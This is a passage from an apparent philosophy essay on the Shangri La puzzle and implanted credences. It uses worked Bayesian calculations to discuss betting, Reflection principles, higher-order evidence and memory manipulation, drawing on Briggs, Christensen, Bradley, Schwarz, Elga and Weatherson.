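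She is certain that she came by the Mountains this time, so this bet is worth $100 to her. On each of the nine other journeys, she thinks the chance of the Mountains is only 0.1, so the same bet is worth (0.1 × $100) − (0.9 × $100) = −$80. She always arrives in the same state of mind, so if she accepts now, she can expect to accept every time, for an expected total of $100 − (9 × $80) = −$620. She expects $0 if she refuses, so she refuses the bet even though she is certain she would win it.

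Refusing is better even if her choices don't match perfectly, as long as accepting now makes her at least 14 percentage points more confident that she accepts on each of the other occasions, since 0.14 × $720 is about $101.

A causal decision theorist, who evaluates an act by what it would cause, would accept the bet. Her choice now doesn't affect her other nine choices, so accepting seems to make her $100 richer whatever she does on those occasions. She reasons this way on every arrival and loses an average of $80 a journey.

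If there are very many journeys, the evidential decision theorist will accept a bet on the Mountains only if the prize is more than about nine times what she could lose. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in the Mountains would demand the same odds, so her bets no longer show that she is certain of the Mountains. Schwarz says only that bets should *perhaps* not match credence in this case.

The remedy also depends on the journey being repeated. If the traveller makes only one journey, she has no other bets to consider. She gives no credence to having come by the Sea, so she accepts a bet that nine travellers in ten lose. Even with one other journey, she accepts, because accepting both bets is worth $100 − $80 = $20 to her. She could protect herself by deciding before the toss, when her credence in the Mountains is still 0.1, to refuse the bet, but once inside she would see no reason to stick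 to that decision.

Even with many journeys, her reasoning leads her to act strangely in other ways. Suppose that on each of the ten journeys she leaves her purse at an inn along the road and has time to search only one route. She is certain that this time the purse is in the mountains. If she searches there, she can expect to do so every time and to recover 1 + (9 × 0.1) = 1.9 purses. If she searches along the coast, she can expect to recover 9 × 0.9 = 8.1. So she searches along the coast, although she is certain that this time the purse isn't there. If a belief is whatever guides a person's actions, as the robot example suggested, it is doubtful that she still believes she came by the Mountains, although she would still infer that she missed the burning lighthouse.

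## Using your own credence as evidence when it may have been altered

A traveller arrives in Shangri La certain that she came by the Mountains, but she knows that the guardians may have implanted this certainty. She can treat it like a reading from a thermometer that someone may have tampered with, rather than simply trusting or ignoring it. White's *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) examines whether people should treat their own beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts, as they often treat other people's.

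### A reading of 0.9

Suppose a woman starts with credence 0.5 in a claim H, investigates, and ends up with a credence of either 0.9 or 0.1. If nobody interferes, H is true 90% of the time when she ends up at 0.9 and 10% of the time when she ends up at 0.1. But she knows there is a 0.5 chance that a manipulator will set her credence to 0.9, whether or not H is true. Later, when she has forgotten how she investigated, she finds that her credence in H is 0.9.

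If H is true, the chance that she would find this is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95. If H is false, it is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55. By Bayes' theorem, her credence should now be:

Cr(H | reading of 0.9) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.55) ≈ 0.63

Finding herself at 0.9 is evidence of tampering, because the manipulator always produces that credence and an investigation without interference produces it only half the time. It raises the probability that he interfered from 1/2 to 2/3. The right credence is 0.9 if nobody interfered and 0.5 if the manipulator did, so hers should be (1/3 × 0.9) + (2/3 × 0.5), or 0.63 again. Weighting the two cases equally would give 0.7, which is too high because it ignores the evidence of tampering. If she had found herself at 0.1, she could have been sure that nobody had interfered, and could have stayed there.

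The reading's strength as evidence also depends on when the manipulator acts. The table shows what her credence should be for three kinds of manipulator.

| Chance of tampering when he is willing to act | He acts whether or not H is true | He acts only if H is false | He acts only if H is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
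| 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

If a manipulator implants only falsehoods, a person's conviction that H can count slightly against H. If the manipulator implants only truths, the conviction is at least as trustworthy as before. Let H be the claim that the coin landed heads. The guardians of Shangri La then belong in the third column, because they act only if the coin landed tails. If they always succeed, and travellers never mistake the road they are on, everyone arrives certain of heads. In that case, that certainty is no evidence about how the coin landed, and a traveller's credence in heads should be 1/2, or 0.1 if the coin has a 9:1 bias towards tails.

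The starting point of 0.5 matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* quotes a rule from White that a person's credence in a conclusion should equal her prior expected reliability about it, and adds that such estimates must account for base rates. Suppose H is the hypothesis that a patient has a disease found in one person in a hundred. A doctor becomes confident of the diagnosis in nine out of ten patients who have the disease and one out of ten who don't. Even if nobody has tampered with her mind, when she finds herself confident, her credence in H should be only about 0.08. If there is also a 0.5 chance that someone made her confident regardless of the facts, it should be about 0.02.

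### What the manipulator has to leave alone

The woman in the first example reads her own credence as 0.9, but her calculation starts from 0.5, which was the reasonable credence before she investigated. If she started from 0.9, she would count the result of her investigation twice and end up at about 0.94. So she has to remember or reconstruct the earlier credence. She should also make the correction only once, because if she treated her corrected credence of 0.63 as a new reading, she would discount the same evidence again.

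She needs two figures, the prior credence in H and the chance of tampering, and the manipulator may have changed either. If he makes her think that H had a prior probability of 0.9, she will calculate a credence of 0.94 and end up more confident than he made her. If he makes her sure that nobody tampers with minds, she will see no reason to correct the reading. *What if I went by the Sea?* accepts this consequence. If the guardians make a traveller nearly certain that she went by the Mountains by making her nearly certain that the story about the guardians is false, she should keep the belief, since it would be irrational to change her mind while sure that nobody is manipulating her.

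Implanted evidence doesn't create this problem, even when it is evidence about the setup. Suppose the guardians give the traveller a false memory of hearing that they retired last year. Her credence in the setup is still what it was on the road, and she can use it to judge how likely such a memory would be if they were still at work. If they implant a credence instead, the calculation works as long as they changed only her opinion about the coin. But she can't confirm this just by consulting her other opinions, because the guardians may have changed those too.

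This doesn't mean she should distrust all her beliefs. The encyclopedia distinguishes two policies for assessing one's own beliefs from an independent standpoint. Under the first, she revises a belief unless she has good independent reason to trust it. Under the second, she revises it only if she has good independent reason to think it mistaken. David Christensen and Katia Vavova argue that the first policy leads to scepticism and the second does not. Under the second, a traveller who knows that the guardians alter beliefs about routes can still trust her beliefs about coins. She has an unaltered prior to return to unless someone has been tampering with her beliefs since the start of her life.

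### Briggs's two repairs of Reflection

The same question arises before any tampering, when a person asks what to believe now, supposing that she will later have credence r in A. According to Reflection, she should have credence r now, which is bad advice if she expects someone to distort her later opinion. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, proposes two replacements for the principle.

Qualified Reflection applies the original equation only to people who are certain that they will respond to new evidence by conditionalizing and that any evidence they become certain of will be true. For such people, given a few idealizing assumptions such as perfect introspection, the equation follows from the probability axioms. But the principle doesn't apply to anyone who even slightly suspects that she will fail to conditionalize.

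Distorted Reflection covers those people by subtracting the error they expect:

Cr₁(A | Cr₂(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ

Dᵣ = Σ [r − Cr₁(A | W)] × Cr₁(W) / Cr₁(Cr₂(A) = r)

Each W combines one body of evidence she might receive with the fact that she ends up at r. For each W, she subtracts the credence she now thinks appropriate given W from r. She then averages these differences, weighting each by how likely W is if she ends up at r. The average, Dᵣ, is positive if she expects to be overconfident in A and negative if she expects to be underconfident.

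The formula is a theorem of the probability calculus, since Dᵣ is r minus the credence she is looking for. Briggs compares it to Bayes' theorem, which also breaks a hard-to-estimate quantity into easier ones. The result is the same if we sort the cases by whether someone has tampered with her. In the example with the reading of 0.9, the gap is 0 if nobody interfered and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if the manipulator did. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, the average gap is about 0.27, so her credence should be about 0.9 − 0.27 = 0.63.

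Briggs agrees with Arntzenius that the Mountain traveller in Shangri La will come to doubt her memories. While still on the road, she therefore expects a later credence that won't fit her evidence, so Qualified Reflection does not apply. With r = 1/2, she came by the Mountains in every W to which she gives any credence, so D is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2. Her credence on the road that she came by the Mountains should be 1/2 − (−1/2) = 1, as it already is.

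We can also apply the formula to a conservative traveller who knows before the toss that the guardians will implant certainty of heads if she goes by the Sea. She will arrive certain of heads on either route. The gap is 0 if she goes by the Mountains and 1 if she goes by the Sea, so D is 1/2. Her credence in heads, given that she will be certain of it, should therefore be 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

LSQ, an imaginary drug from an earlier paper by Christensen, makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose someone's credence that she can fly this way is now 0.001, and she can imagine no evidence that would justify 99% confidence. D is then 0.99 − 0.001 = 0.989, so learning that she will be 99% confident should leave her credence at 0.001.

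Briggs adds a version in which she might get good evidence that she can fly, because God might descend from the clouds and announce it. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that she will take LSQ and, independently, a 1% chance of the announcement, D is about 0.49. Her credence that she can fly, given that she will be 99% confident of it, should then be about 0.50. If the announcement has only a one-in-a-million chance, that credence is again about 0.001.

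A belief can be informative even if someone else caused it. Briggs discusses a magician, Persi, who is eloquent enough to make a listener certain of whatever he reports about a coin toss. The listener is 90% sure that Persi knows the result and thinks that otherwise he is guessing. Supposing that she will become certain of heads, D is 0.05, and she should now be 95% confident of heads.

### Deferring to an earlier self

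Someone who departs from Reflection will accept a series of bets that is sure to lose money. Briggs replies that this shows self-doubt rather than incoherence. The bettor suspects that her later credences will not fit her earlier ones, which is reasonable if she is about to take LSQ. The fault lies in the later change of mind, not in expecting it.

Bradley (2024), in *How to lose your memory without losing your money*, argues that the person can sometimes correct her credence after the change. Suppose she was 0.9 confident that a day would be cloudy, but has forgotten why and is now only 0.5 confident. A bookmaker offers her a bet that, combined with one she made earlier, would guarantee a loss. If she knows that the two bets together guarantee a loss, she can infer that she used to be more confident of clouds. Since she was better informed then, she should raise her credence and refuse the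 bet. Accepting a series of bets that guarantees a loss is a clear sign of irrationality only if the person knows the stakes and odds throughout. Bradley calls such a series an explicit Dutch strategy.

This weakens the betting argument against travellers who switch to a credence of 1/2. In that argument, a Mountain traveller buys a ticket on heads while on the road and a ticket on tails once inside, and the two together guarantee a loss. Suppose the bookmaker truthfully tells her, before she buys the second ticket, that buying it would guarantee a loss. She can infer that she already holds a ticket on heads, which she would never have bought on the coast road. She is then certain again that she came through the Mountains, so she declines the second ticket. The bookmaker can exploit her only by withholding information that would restore her earlier belief.

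Bradley suggests that a person is coherent over time if her earlier and later selves agree about which of them is better placed to judge, and the other defers. A drug can prevent this by making someone confident that it will be cloudy and convinced that her earlier doubts were irrational. Neither self then defers to the other, and she will make a losing pair of bets even if she knows the details of both. Bradley notes that she must also forget taking the drug, because otherwise she would know that her earlier credence was better.

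### Christensen's drugs

Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, also had to stipulate that a drug affects memory. Higher-order evidence is evidence about whether someone has responded well to their evidence, rather than about the matter itself. In his main example, a volunteer joins a study of a drug that makes 80% of people get simple logic puzzles wrong almost every time, though they feel normal. For practice, the experimenters ask him what must be true if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. He is extremely confident that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that the drug was in his coffee.

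Christensen thinks the volunteer should become much less confident, even if he is immune and his reasoning was flawless. The volunteer can't argue that his answer is obviously correct and so he must be immune, since he has watched videos of affected people who were just as sure of absurd answers. He has to bracket his reasons (set them aside to some extent), even though they still entail his answer. People disagree about how far his confidence should drop. Christensen has met some who think it should be no higher than 20%, some who think it should not change, and some in between.

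He contrasts this with ordinary evidence that weakens an argument. A juror is convinced that Jocko committed a murder, then learns that Jocko has an identical twin who fits the same evidence. She should be less sure, but she can still use all her evidence and her usual way of weighing it. If she learns instead that someone gave her a drug that distorts her judgment of what explains what, the case against Jocko is as strong as before, but she can't rely on her assessment of it.

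Someone who knows that her mountain images are fake is like the juror who hears about the twin. She has learned that one source is uninformative, so she can discount it and still trust her judgement. But someone who suspects an implanted credence is like the juror who hears about the drug, because she has reason to doubt the judgement itself.

The part about memory comes from an example in which a scientist expects an experimental result on Monday. On Sunday, she is confident that a certain result would mean her hypothesis is true, whether or not someone drugs her at breakfast. On Monday, she gets this result and learns that her coffee contained a drug that disrupts judgements about explanations. Christensen thinks she should no longer be confident in the hypothesis, so her Monday credence should be lower than her Sunday credence on the supposition that all this would happen.

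Christensen adds that the drug also distorts people's memories of their earlier credences. This addresses the possible objection that an ideal thinker would remember Sunday's judgement and, if rationally certain of that memory, could rely on it and ignore her doubts about her reasoning on Monday. With this addition, she may have a vivid and accurate memory of Sunday's judgement and still be unable to rely on it, because she has evidence that the drug might have affected her, even if it didn't.

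In this respect she resembles the Mountain traveller, whose mind the guardians leave alone. The added condition also shows that if the guardians implant a credence in the Sea traveller, they must not leave her a trustworthy memory of having been certain of the Sea. With that memory, she could defer to her earlier self.

Christensen once thought cases like the scientist's were counterexamples to conditionalization. He withdrew the claim because she also learns that it is now Monday, and it is unclear how the rule should handle information about one's position in time. The same complication arises for a traveller who learns that she is now inside Shangri La.

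### Whether setting aside one's reasoning is a loss

According to Christensen, the volunteer's best response still involves a loss, because he has to doubt something that follows from what he knows. One could avoid this conclusion by writing a single rule that specifies the right belief for every situation, including those involving drugs. Anyone who followed the rule would be weighing all their evidence properly. Christensen replies that a moral rule could likewise specify when to break a promise to relieve suffering, but keeping promises would still be valuable.

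The woman who finds her credence at 0.9 can estimate what she gains and loses by making the correction. The table gives the average Brier loss (the squared distance between credence and truth) for people in her position.

| | Share of people who find themselves at 0.9 | Loss if they stay at 0.9 | Loss if they move to 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interfered | 1/3 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| The manipulator interfered | 2/3 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
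| Everyone | 1 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The correction makes people whom the manipulator left alone less accurate, but it makes the group as a whole more accurate. Since the woman can't tell whether he interfered with her, she should expect the correction to help. Someone who knew that he hadn't would expect it to make her less accurate.

This result fits a distinction by Miriam Schoenfield, described in the encyclopedia, between the best plan to make and the best plan to carry out perfectly. For a person who is always late, the best plan to carry out perfectly would be to leave at 10:30, but she may do best to plan to leave at 10:00. Similarly, "believe what your evidence supports" may be the best plan to carry out perfectly, but a person who suspects her reasoning is faulty does better to make a more cautious plan. Sophie Horowitz objects that if we judge plans by their results, "have a sandwich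 before reasoning" might also count as an epistemic plan.

Some philosophers think no correction is needed. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, for example, argues that a thinker's original evidence supports her conclusion as strongly as before, so she should keep the conclusion while doubting that her evidence supports it. The volunteer, who still has the puzzle in front of him, could take this position. It is less helpful to a traveller with an implanted credence, who has no supporting argument to go through again and so can discount her certainty without ignoring any good reason that she can now identify.

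### Beliefs whose evidence one has forgotten

Most people cannot say how they acquired much of what they believe. *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence* (Sakuragi, 2024) discusses two examples from Alvin Goldman. In the first, Sally reads in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her. A year later she still believes it but has forgotten where she read it. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified. In the second, she read it in the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, and Goldman thinks her belief is not justified, although she can't now tell which of the two she read.

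If a retained belief is evidence that one once had good grounds for it, as Schwarz suggests, then both Sallys have that evidence. The thermometer comparison supports treating them alike when we ask what they should now conclude. Each can consider only how reliable her beliefs about food are in general, and the Sally who read the tabloid is unlucky. A person with an implanted belief who has never heard of manipulators is in much the same position.

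Sakuragi argues that a belief rarely survives by itself once its evidence is gone. To keep it, a person normally needs many related dispositions, including a tendency to feel that she is remembering when the belief comes to mind. If she has compelling reason to suspect that this feeling is misleading, she may question whether she is remembering anything. This suggests that a careless implant could be detected by the absence of related dispositions. Someone who is sure that broccoli is healthy but has no inclination to buy it, recommend it or connect it with anything else she knows about food has some reason to wonder where the belief came from.

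Learning about a manipulator doesn't always cancel the evidence that a retained belief provides. Suppose Sally would start from a credence of 0.5 on the broccoli question, and her belief would justify a credence of 0.9 if nobody had interfered. She then hears that the broccoli growers' association implants beliefs.

- If it implants this belief in everyone, whatever the truth, her having the belief tells her nothing, and she should return to 0.5.
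- If it reaches a random half of the population, she should move to 0.63.
- If it implants only beliefs about how to cook broccoli, she can stay at 0.9.
- If it implants the belief only when good trials have confirmed it, she can also stay at about 0.9, even if she is sure that she acquired it in this way.

So knowing about the manipulation completely cancels the evidence only if she was just as likely to have the belief whether or not it was true. In that case she should go back to her prior credence, but she can still be confident about broccoli if she already had other good evidence that vegetables are healthy.

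### A signal arranged beforehand

A person who expects an implant may be able to decide in advance what her later credence will be evidence for. Schwarz describes a way to do this in a variation on the Three Chests case, in which the watcher starts with credence 1/3 that the treasure is in the red chest. The experimenter opens that chest on Monday. If she sees the treasure there, overnight he implants a strong belief that the chest was empty; otherwise he leaves her beliefs alone.

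She can prepare for this by being disposed to become undecided about the red chest if she sees the treasure in it. When she wakes up on Tuesday, she checks how confident she is. If the chest was empty, she is still sure that it was. If she is undecided, she must have seen the treasure there, so she can become certain that it is in the red chest. An intermediate credence would normally show a lack of information, but here it is conclusive evidence of where the treasure is.

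The disposition has to take effect after the implant, because if she became undecided on Monday evening, the experimenter would replace her indecision with certainty during the night. On Tuesday, she must also still know about the arrangement and be able to introspect her credence before she draws any conclusion from it, since drawing a conclusion ends her indecision.

The signal is useful even if it sometimes fails. Suppose that one time in ten the disposition doesn't work and she wakes up with the implanted certainty. If she is undecided, she can still be sure that the treasure is in the red chest. If she is certain that the chest was empty, her credence that the treasure is there should be (1/3 × 0.1) / (1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3), or about 0.05.

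For the disposition to take effect only when it should, something in her other than the altered belief has to preserve a trace of what she saw. An experimenter who knows about the plan can find this trace and remove it, or he can also make her undecided when the chest was empty. In the original Three Chests case, the reset removes every such trace, and she wakes up sure that the red chest was empty, whether or not she saw the treasure in it.

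## Weighing an implanted belief against the setup you know

In the original Shangri La story, the setup gives a traveller reason to doubt her belief that she came by the Mountains, but it never implies that the belief is false. Under different rules, the setup can imply that. *What if I went by the Sea?* discusses three such cases, two suggested by the philosopher David Chalmers and a simpler one by Schwarz. In all three, the guardians can replace a traveller's credences as well as her evidence.

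### A second coin at the gate

In Chalmers's first case, a coin toss determines the route as before, heads for the Mountains and tails for the Sea. When the traveller arrives, by either route, a second toss determines whether the guardians leave her alone (heads) or replace her memories and beliefs about the journey with those of someone who took the other route (tails). So some travellers now end up with false Sea memories too.

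Suppose she goes by the Mountains and the second coin lands heads. Schwarz thinks that a conservative traveller should stay certain of her route. Just before she arrives, she is certain that she came by the Mountains, but she doesn't know whether she will go on remembering them or suddenly have a false belief and false memories of a journey by the Sea. Once inside, she notices that she has no Sea memories, so she concludes that the second coin landed heads.

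Schwarz then gives both coins a 9:1 bias towards tails.

| Route | Second coin | Chance | Memories and beliefs inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | Tails | 0.81 | Mountains |
| Sea | Heads | 0.09 | Sea |
| Mountains | Tails | 0.09 | Sea |
| Mountains | Heads | 0.01 | Mountains |

If she had slept through the journey and had only her Mountain memories to go by, her credence that she came by the Sea should be 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. But Schwarz points out that the Mountain traveller was awake and learned on the road that the first coin had landed heads. Given that, she can have Mountain memories only if the second coin also landed heads, however unlikely that was.

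Her reasoning is valid and her conclusion is true. But on average, 81 of every 82 travellers who arrive with Mountain memories came by the Sea, and they can all reason the same way. Each is certain that she saw the mountains, notices that she has no Sea memories, and concludes that the second coin landed heads, so all 81 are wrong about both coins.

This alone doesn't show that the Mountain traveller is unreasonable, because anyone can be grouped with people who are mostly deceived. Weatherson makes this point about Sati, the Vegemite eater whose memories the priests leave alone. She belongs to the class of herself and everyone with unreliable memories, but that gives her no reason to distrust her own. He thinks the class has to matter epistemically, and suggests that the relevant one here is people who have had their memories erased or have reason to suspect it. Unlike Sati, the Mountain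 traveller is in that class, because she knows that the guardians had a nine-in-ten chance of swapping her memories.

The conservative policy also does badly when we judge it from the standpoint of a traveller on the road. In the 9:1 case with a single coin, conservative travellers who went by the Mountains were at least sure to be right. Here, a conservative traveller has a nine-in-ten chance of ending up certain of the wrong route, whichever road she is on. A traveller who follows her present evidence will have a credence in the Mountains of 1/82 if she arrives with Mountain memories, and 1/2 if she arrives with Sea memories, since those are as likely to be false as true. The table shows the average Brier loss she can expect on each road.

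| | Keep the belief one arrives with | Follow present evidence |
|---|---|---|
| On the mountain road | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| On the coast road | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Before the first toss | 0.90 | 0.05 |

So even a traveller who is looking at the mountains should expect to be less accurate if she follows the conservative policy. She would do better still by planning to become certain of the Mountains whatever she later seems to remember. In *Shangri La Variations*, Schwarz recommends such a plan to someone who knows her road but cannot make her later beliefs depend on her earlier ones. But he doesn't call the result rational, because he assesses rationality from an ur-prior, which contains no information about how the coin landed. On that prior, a traveller who has Mountain memories and knows about the two coins should have a credence of 1/82 in the Mountains.

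In his 2025 paper on Sleeping Beauty, Schwarz gives another example that counts against the earlier verdict. Someone knows that a coin toss determined whether the wall in front of her is painted red or only looks red because of the lighting. He says she can't rationally be confident that the wall is red, even if it is, because a sceptical scenario with a known chance deserves credence in proportion to that chance. By that standard, the Mountain traveller should have a credence of 81/82 in having come by the Sea.

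The 81 Sea travellers saw which way they were going and still became certain of the Mountains. This is a reply to the objection that the traveller, unlike the person at the wall, once had better information because she saw which way she was going.

In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) discusses a woman who learns that a coin was tossed while she slept. If it landed tails, her brain is now in a vat, receiving the experiences she would have had anyway. She might say that she was lucky and the coin landed heads. Elga finds this unconvincing and thinks she should be seriously uncertain whether she is in a vat. The Mountain traveller's conclusion that the second coin landed heads is much the same as the woman's answer, and the odds against the traveller are worse.

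Elga is more willing to let a person stand by her considered judgements when chance has influenced those judgements and not just how things appear to her. If nobody could reasonably stand by such judgements, he argues, no reasonable person could ever learn that a coin toss had determined how she judges. This argument gives the traveller little reason to keep her belief about the route, because she can accept that a coin toss may have determined it and correct it using her knowledge of the setup, which the guardians have left alone.

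### Guardians who always swap

In Chalmers's second case, the second coin can only land tails, so the guardians always swap the traveller's memories and beliefs for those of the other route. Schwarz says that it surely seems irrational to stick to the implanted memories here, and he thinks that even a conservative traveller can avoid doing so. Suppose she went by the Sea. The following claims cannot all be true:

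1. The setup is as the guardians described it.
2. She came by the Mountains.
3. She has Mountain memories inside Shangri La.

If the first two were true, the guardians would have given her Sea memories.

Schwarz assumes that the guardians don't implant inconsistent beliefs, so they can't make her confident of all three claims. If they make her 99% confident that she is on the mountain road and leave her 99% confident of the setup, she has to be at least 98% confident that both are true, and therefore that she is about to have Sea memories. She is then surprised to have Mountain memories. In the original story, the Mountain memories were irrelevant because she expected them on either route. Here they are strong evidence that she is wrong about either the route or the setup, so the conservative principle allows her to change her mind.

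Which belief she should give up depends on her credences when the evidence arrived. Schwarz compares her credence that the setup is true and she has Mountain memories with her credence that she came by the Mountains and has Mountain memories. If she remains confident of the setup, her credence that she came by the Mountains should drop close to zero.

We can illustrate this with some numbers. Let m be her implanted credence that she came by the Mountains and s her credence in the setup, and treat the two claims as independent. Assume also that her memories are accurate if the setup is false. She can then have Mountain memories in two ways. Either she came by the Mountains and the setup is false, which has probability m(1 − s), or she came by the Sea and the setup is true, which has probability (1 − m)s. Once she has Mountain memories, her odds for the Mountains should be:

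m / (1 − m) × (1 − s) / s

If the guardians set m to 0.99, the first factor is 99. The table's last column gives the result for someone who ignores the implanted credence and starts from the fair coin, with m at 1/2.

| Credence in the setup before the gate | Credence in the Mountains, starting from the implanted 0.99 | Credence in the Mountains, starting from the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
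| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

In the first row, the false belief about her route also leads her to give up a true belief about the guardians. She ends up 92% confident that she came by the Mountains. If she did, she could have Mountain memories only if the setup were false, so her credence in the setup falls from 0.9 to about 0.08. In the last row, she trusts the setup enough to conclude that she probably came by the Sea.

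The exact figures depend on the assumption of independence, but which route she should favour does not. Let x be her credence that she came by the Mountains *and* the setup is true. Her Mountain memories rule out this combination. This leaves m − x for the Mountains and s − x for the Sea, so she should favour the Mountains if m is greater than s and the Sea if s is greater than m. If they are equal, she should have credence 1/2 in each route, however the two claims are related. To deceive her, the guardians therefore have to make her more confident of the false route than she is of the setup.

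They could try to make her completely certain of the route while she was also certain of the setup. She would then have credence 0 in having Mountain memories, so conditionalization wouldn't tell her what to believe when she had them.

The calculation still gives the implant more weight than it seems to deserve. It treats the 0.99 as information she had about the route before the memories arrived, but if the setup is true, the guardians produced both the 0.99 and the memories. Someone who treats her own conviction as a reading that may have been altered would start from the coin's odds. She would end up correctly confident of the Sea in all three rows.

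### If the implants are inconsistent

If the guardians do implant inconsistent beliefs, Schwarz says the traveller should first make them consistent, presumably by becoming less confident in all three claims. Suppose she arrives with a credence of 0.99 in each. At most two of the claims can be true, so consistent credences in them add up to at most 2. If she lowers hers equally and no further than necessary, each will be 2/3. When she then considers her memories and becomes certain of the third claim, her credences in the Mountains and in the setup will each be 1/2.

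But it is unclear why she should lower them equally. The conservative principle doesn't settle this, because it concerns how consistent beliefs should respond to information. She could instead ask what supports each belief. If she clearly remembers the guardians explaining the setup, and knows that her belief about the route is the kind they alter, she has reason to give up most of her confidence in the route.

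### Why certainty makes such a difference

The same formula applies to the first case, with the two coins. Suppose the traveller is certain of the setup, and let u be the chance that the second coin lands tails. Her memories may be accurate because of how the second coin landed, just as they could be accurate in the second case because the setup was false, so u takes the place of s. If her credence in the Mountains is 0.99 just before the gate, then once she has Mountain memories it should fall to 0.92 if u is 0.9, and to 0.09 if u is 0.999.

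Schwarz's Mountain traveller doesn't change her mind, because her credence in the Mountains is exactly 1. Even if the second coin had only one chance in a million of landing heads, she would conclude that it landed heads. She has to give something up only when heads is impossible. It is hard to see why it should matter so much whether the swap is certain or almost certain.

A Mountain traveller with a credence of 0.99 allows a 1% chance that someone painted the scenery, so she loses confidence gradually, with no such jump, as the swap becomes more likely. If the chance of heads is one in a thousand and the coin lands heads, she will conclude that she probably came by the Sea. She will be wrong because something very unlikely happened, not because she reasoned badly.

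A traveler who starts from the coin can also learn more from her memories if the guardians always swap them than if they do so half the time. If they always swap, Mountain memories show that she came by the Sea. If a fair second coin decides whether they swap, her memories are as likely to be false as true and give her no evidence about her route.

### When the setup rules out the Mountains

Schwarz's own case involves no coins, and the traveller knows that she will go by the Sea and that the guardians will replace her memories with memories of the Mountains when she arrives. Here too, "memories" can include credences. In this case the setup entails that she came by the Sea, so she can't be confident of both the setup and the Mountains, even before she has any Mountain memories. If her credences are consistent, her credence in the Mountains (m) and her credence in the setup (s) add up to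 at most 1. To raise m to 0.99, the guardians have to lower s to 0.01 or less.

On Schwarz's view, the subject should keep the implanted belief if the manipulators also lower her credence in the setup. If they change only her evidence, she should ignore the new memories, as in the original story.

The guardians could also choose something in between, such as a credence of 0.6 in the Mountains and 0.3 in the setup, leaving 0.1 for a journey by the Sea with no tampering. If her memories are accurate unless the setup is true, her Mountain memories rule out only this last possibility. Her credence in the Mountains should then rise to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.67. Her memories could correct the implant when the guardians always swapped, but they can't here, because she would expect them both after an ordinary mountain journey and under the setup.

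If the guardians change only her credences, she may still clearly remember the conversation in which they explained what they would do, and that memory is evidence for the setup. In that case, the conservative principle and the Present Evidence Principle conflict on whether she should trust the implant.

| What the guardians change | Conservative principle | Present Evidence Principle |
|---|---|---|
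| Her evidence about the route | Sea | Sea |
| Her evidence about the route, and her credences in the route and the setup | Mountains | Sea |
| All of these, and her evidence about the setup | Mountains | Mountains |

In the second row, someone who goes by her present evidence can work out the truth, because the guardians told her their plan and she should expect to become suddenly convinced that they were lying if they carried it out. To deceive her, the guardians also have to tamper with her evidence about the setup, perhaps by giving her a false memory of a guard admitting that the whole story was a joke. Schwarz's advice to keep the implanted belief is therefore more plausible in the third row than in the second, where she has good evidence against the belief but gives that evidence almost no weight.

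### Whether she can be faulted for trusting the implant

Suppose the guardians have changed all of this, and the traveller is nearly certain that nobody has manipulated her. It is hard to think of advice that would help her. Schwarz advises the watcher in Three Chests to compensate for the threat to her memory, but the traveller can't use this advice because she no longer believes her memory was ever threatened. If she distrusted her memory anyway, she would have to distrust it after every ordinary journey too.

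Weatherson is stricter about Joe, the deceived Marmite eater, and thinks Joe should not be very confident of his route. Joe's position is similar to the traveller's, because the priests also give him a false memory of seeing someone else face the coin toss, so he seems to have good reason to think he was never at risk.

This sounds less harsh if we judge the belief separately from the person who holds it. Weatherson uses "rational" mainly for beliefs and other states, and "wise" for people. He leaves open whether a wise person might sometimes have beliefs that don't match her evidence. One could therefore say that Joe's confidence is not rational, because he lacks Sati's evidence, but that he is not unwise to be confident. The same could be true of the traveller.

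Weatherson also thinks that people can get into situations where every option is irrational. His example is Ned, who has decided to buy a wooden bed although his evidence clearly shows that he would prefer a metal one. As Ned drives to the shop, going on is irrational, but so is reopening a settled question without a new reason. The traveller's belief about her route is also settled, and she sees no reason to reconsider it. But Ned could have avoided his dilemma by making a better decision earlier. The traveller made no mistake, so it would be much less fair to hold her responsible for hers.

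On Elga's view, learning that something irrelevant influenced a belief should make a person less confident only if the influence put her at risk of violating her own standards of reasoning. In his example, a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to be at risk of oxygen deprivation, which can impair reasoning without warning. She should lose confidence in the calculation even if she did it perfectly. A pilot who doesn't know she is so high has no such reason for doubt, and the traveller who is sure that nobody manipulated her is in a similar position.

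Her excuse may not last, though. Suppose her credence in the setup is 0.001, and a guard shows her a film of the guardians altering her beliefs. If she thinks she is 10,000 times more likely to see such a film with the setup than without it, her credence in the setup should rise to about 0.91, and she should conclude that she probably came by the Sea. Schwarz describes a similar recovery in the Sleeping Beauty case. If Beauty gave the experiment negligible credence beforehand and learns about it after she wakes up, she should end up with the same credence in heads as if she had known all along.

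If the guardians set her credence in the setup to exactly 0, conditionalizing on the film can't raise it. She would have to explain away the film, the guard's confession and anything else she was shown. Elga's discussion of Jill suggests that this would be unreasonable. Jill's parents tell her that when she was a baby, they tossed a coin to decide whether to give her a treatment that would make arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive or one with the opposite effect. They show her the drugs, a video of the coin toss and an old newspaper report. Elga thinks it would be absurd to say she must keep believing that her parents are lying or deluded.

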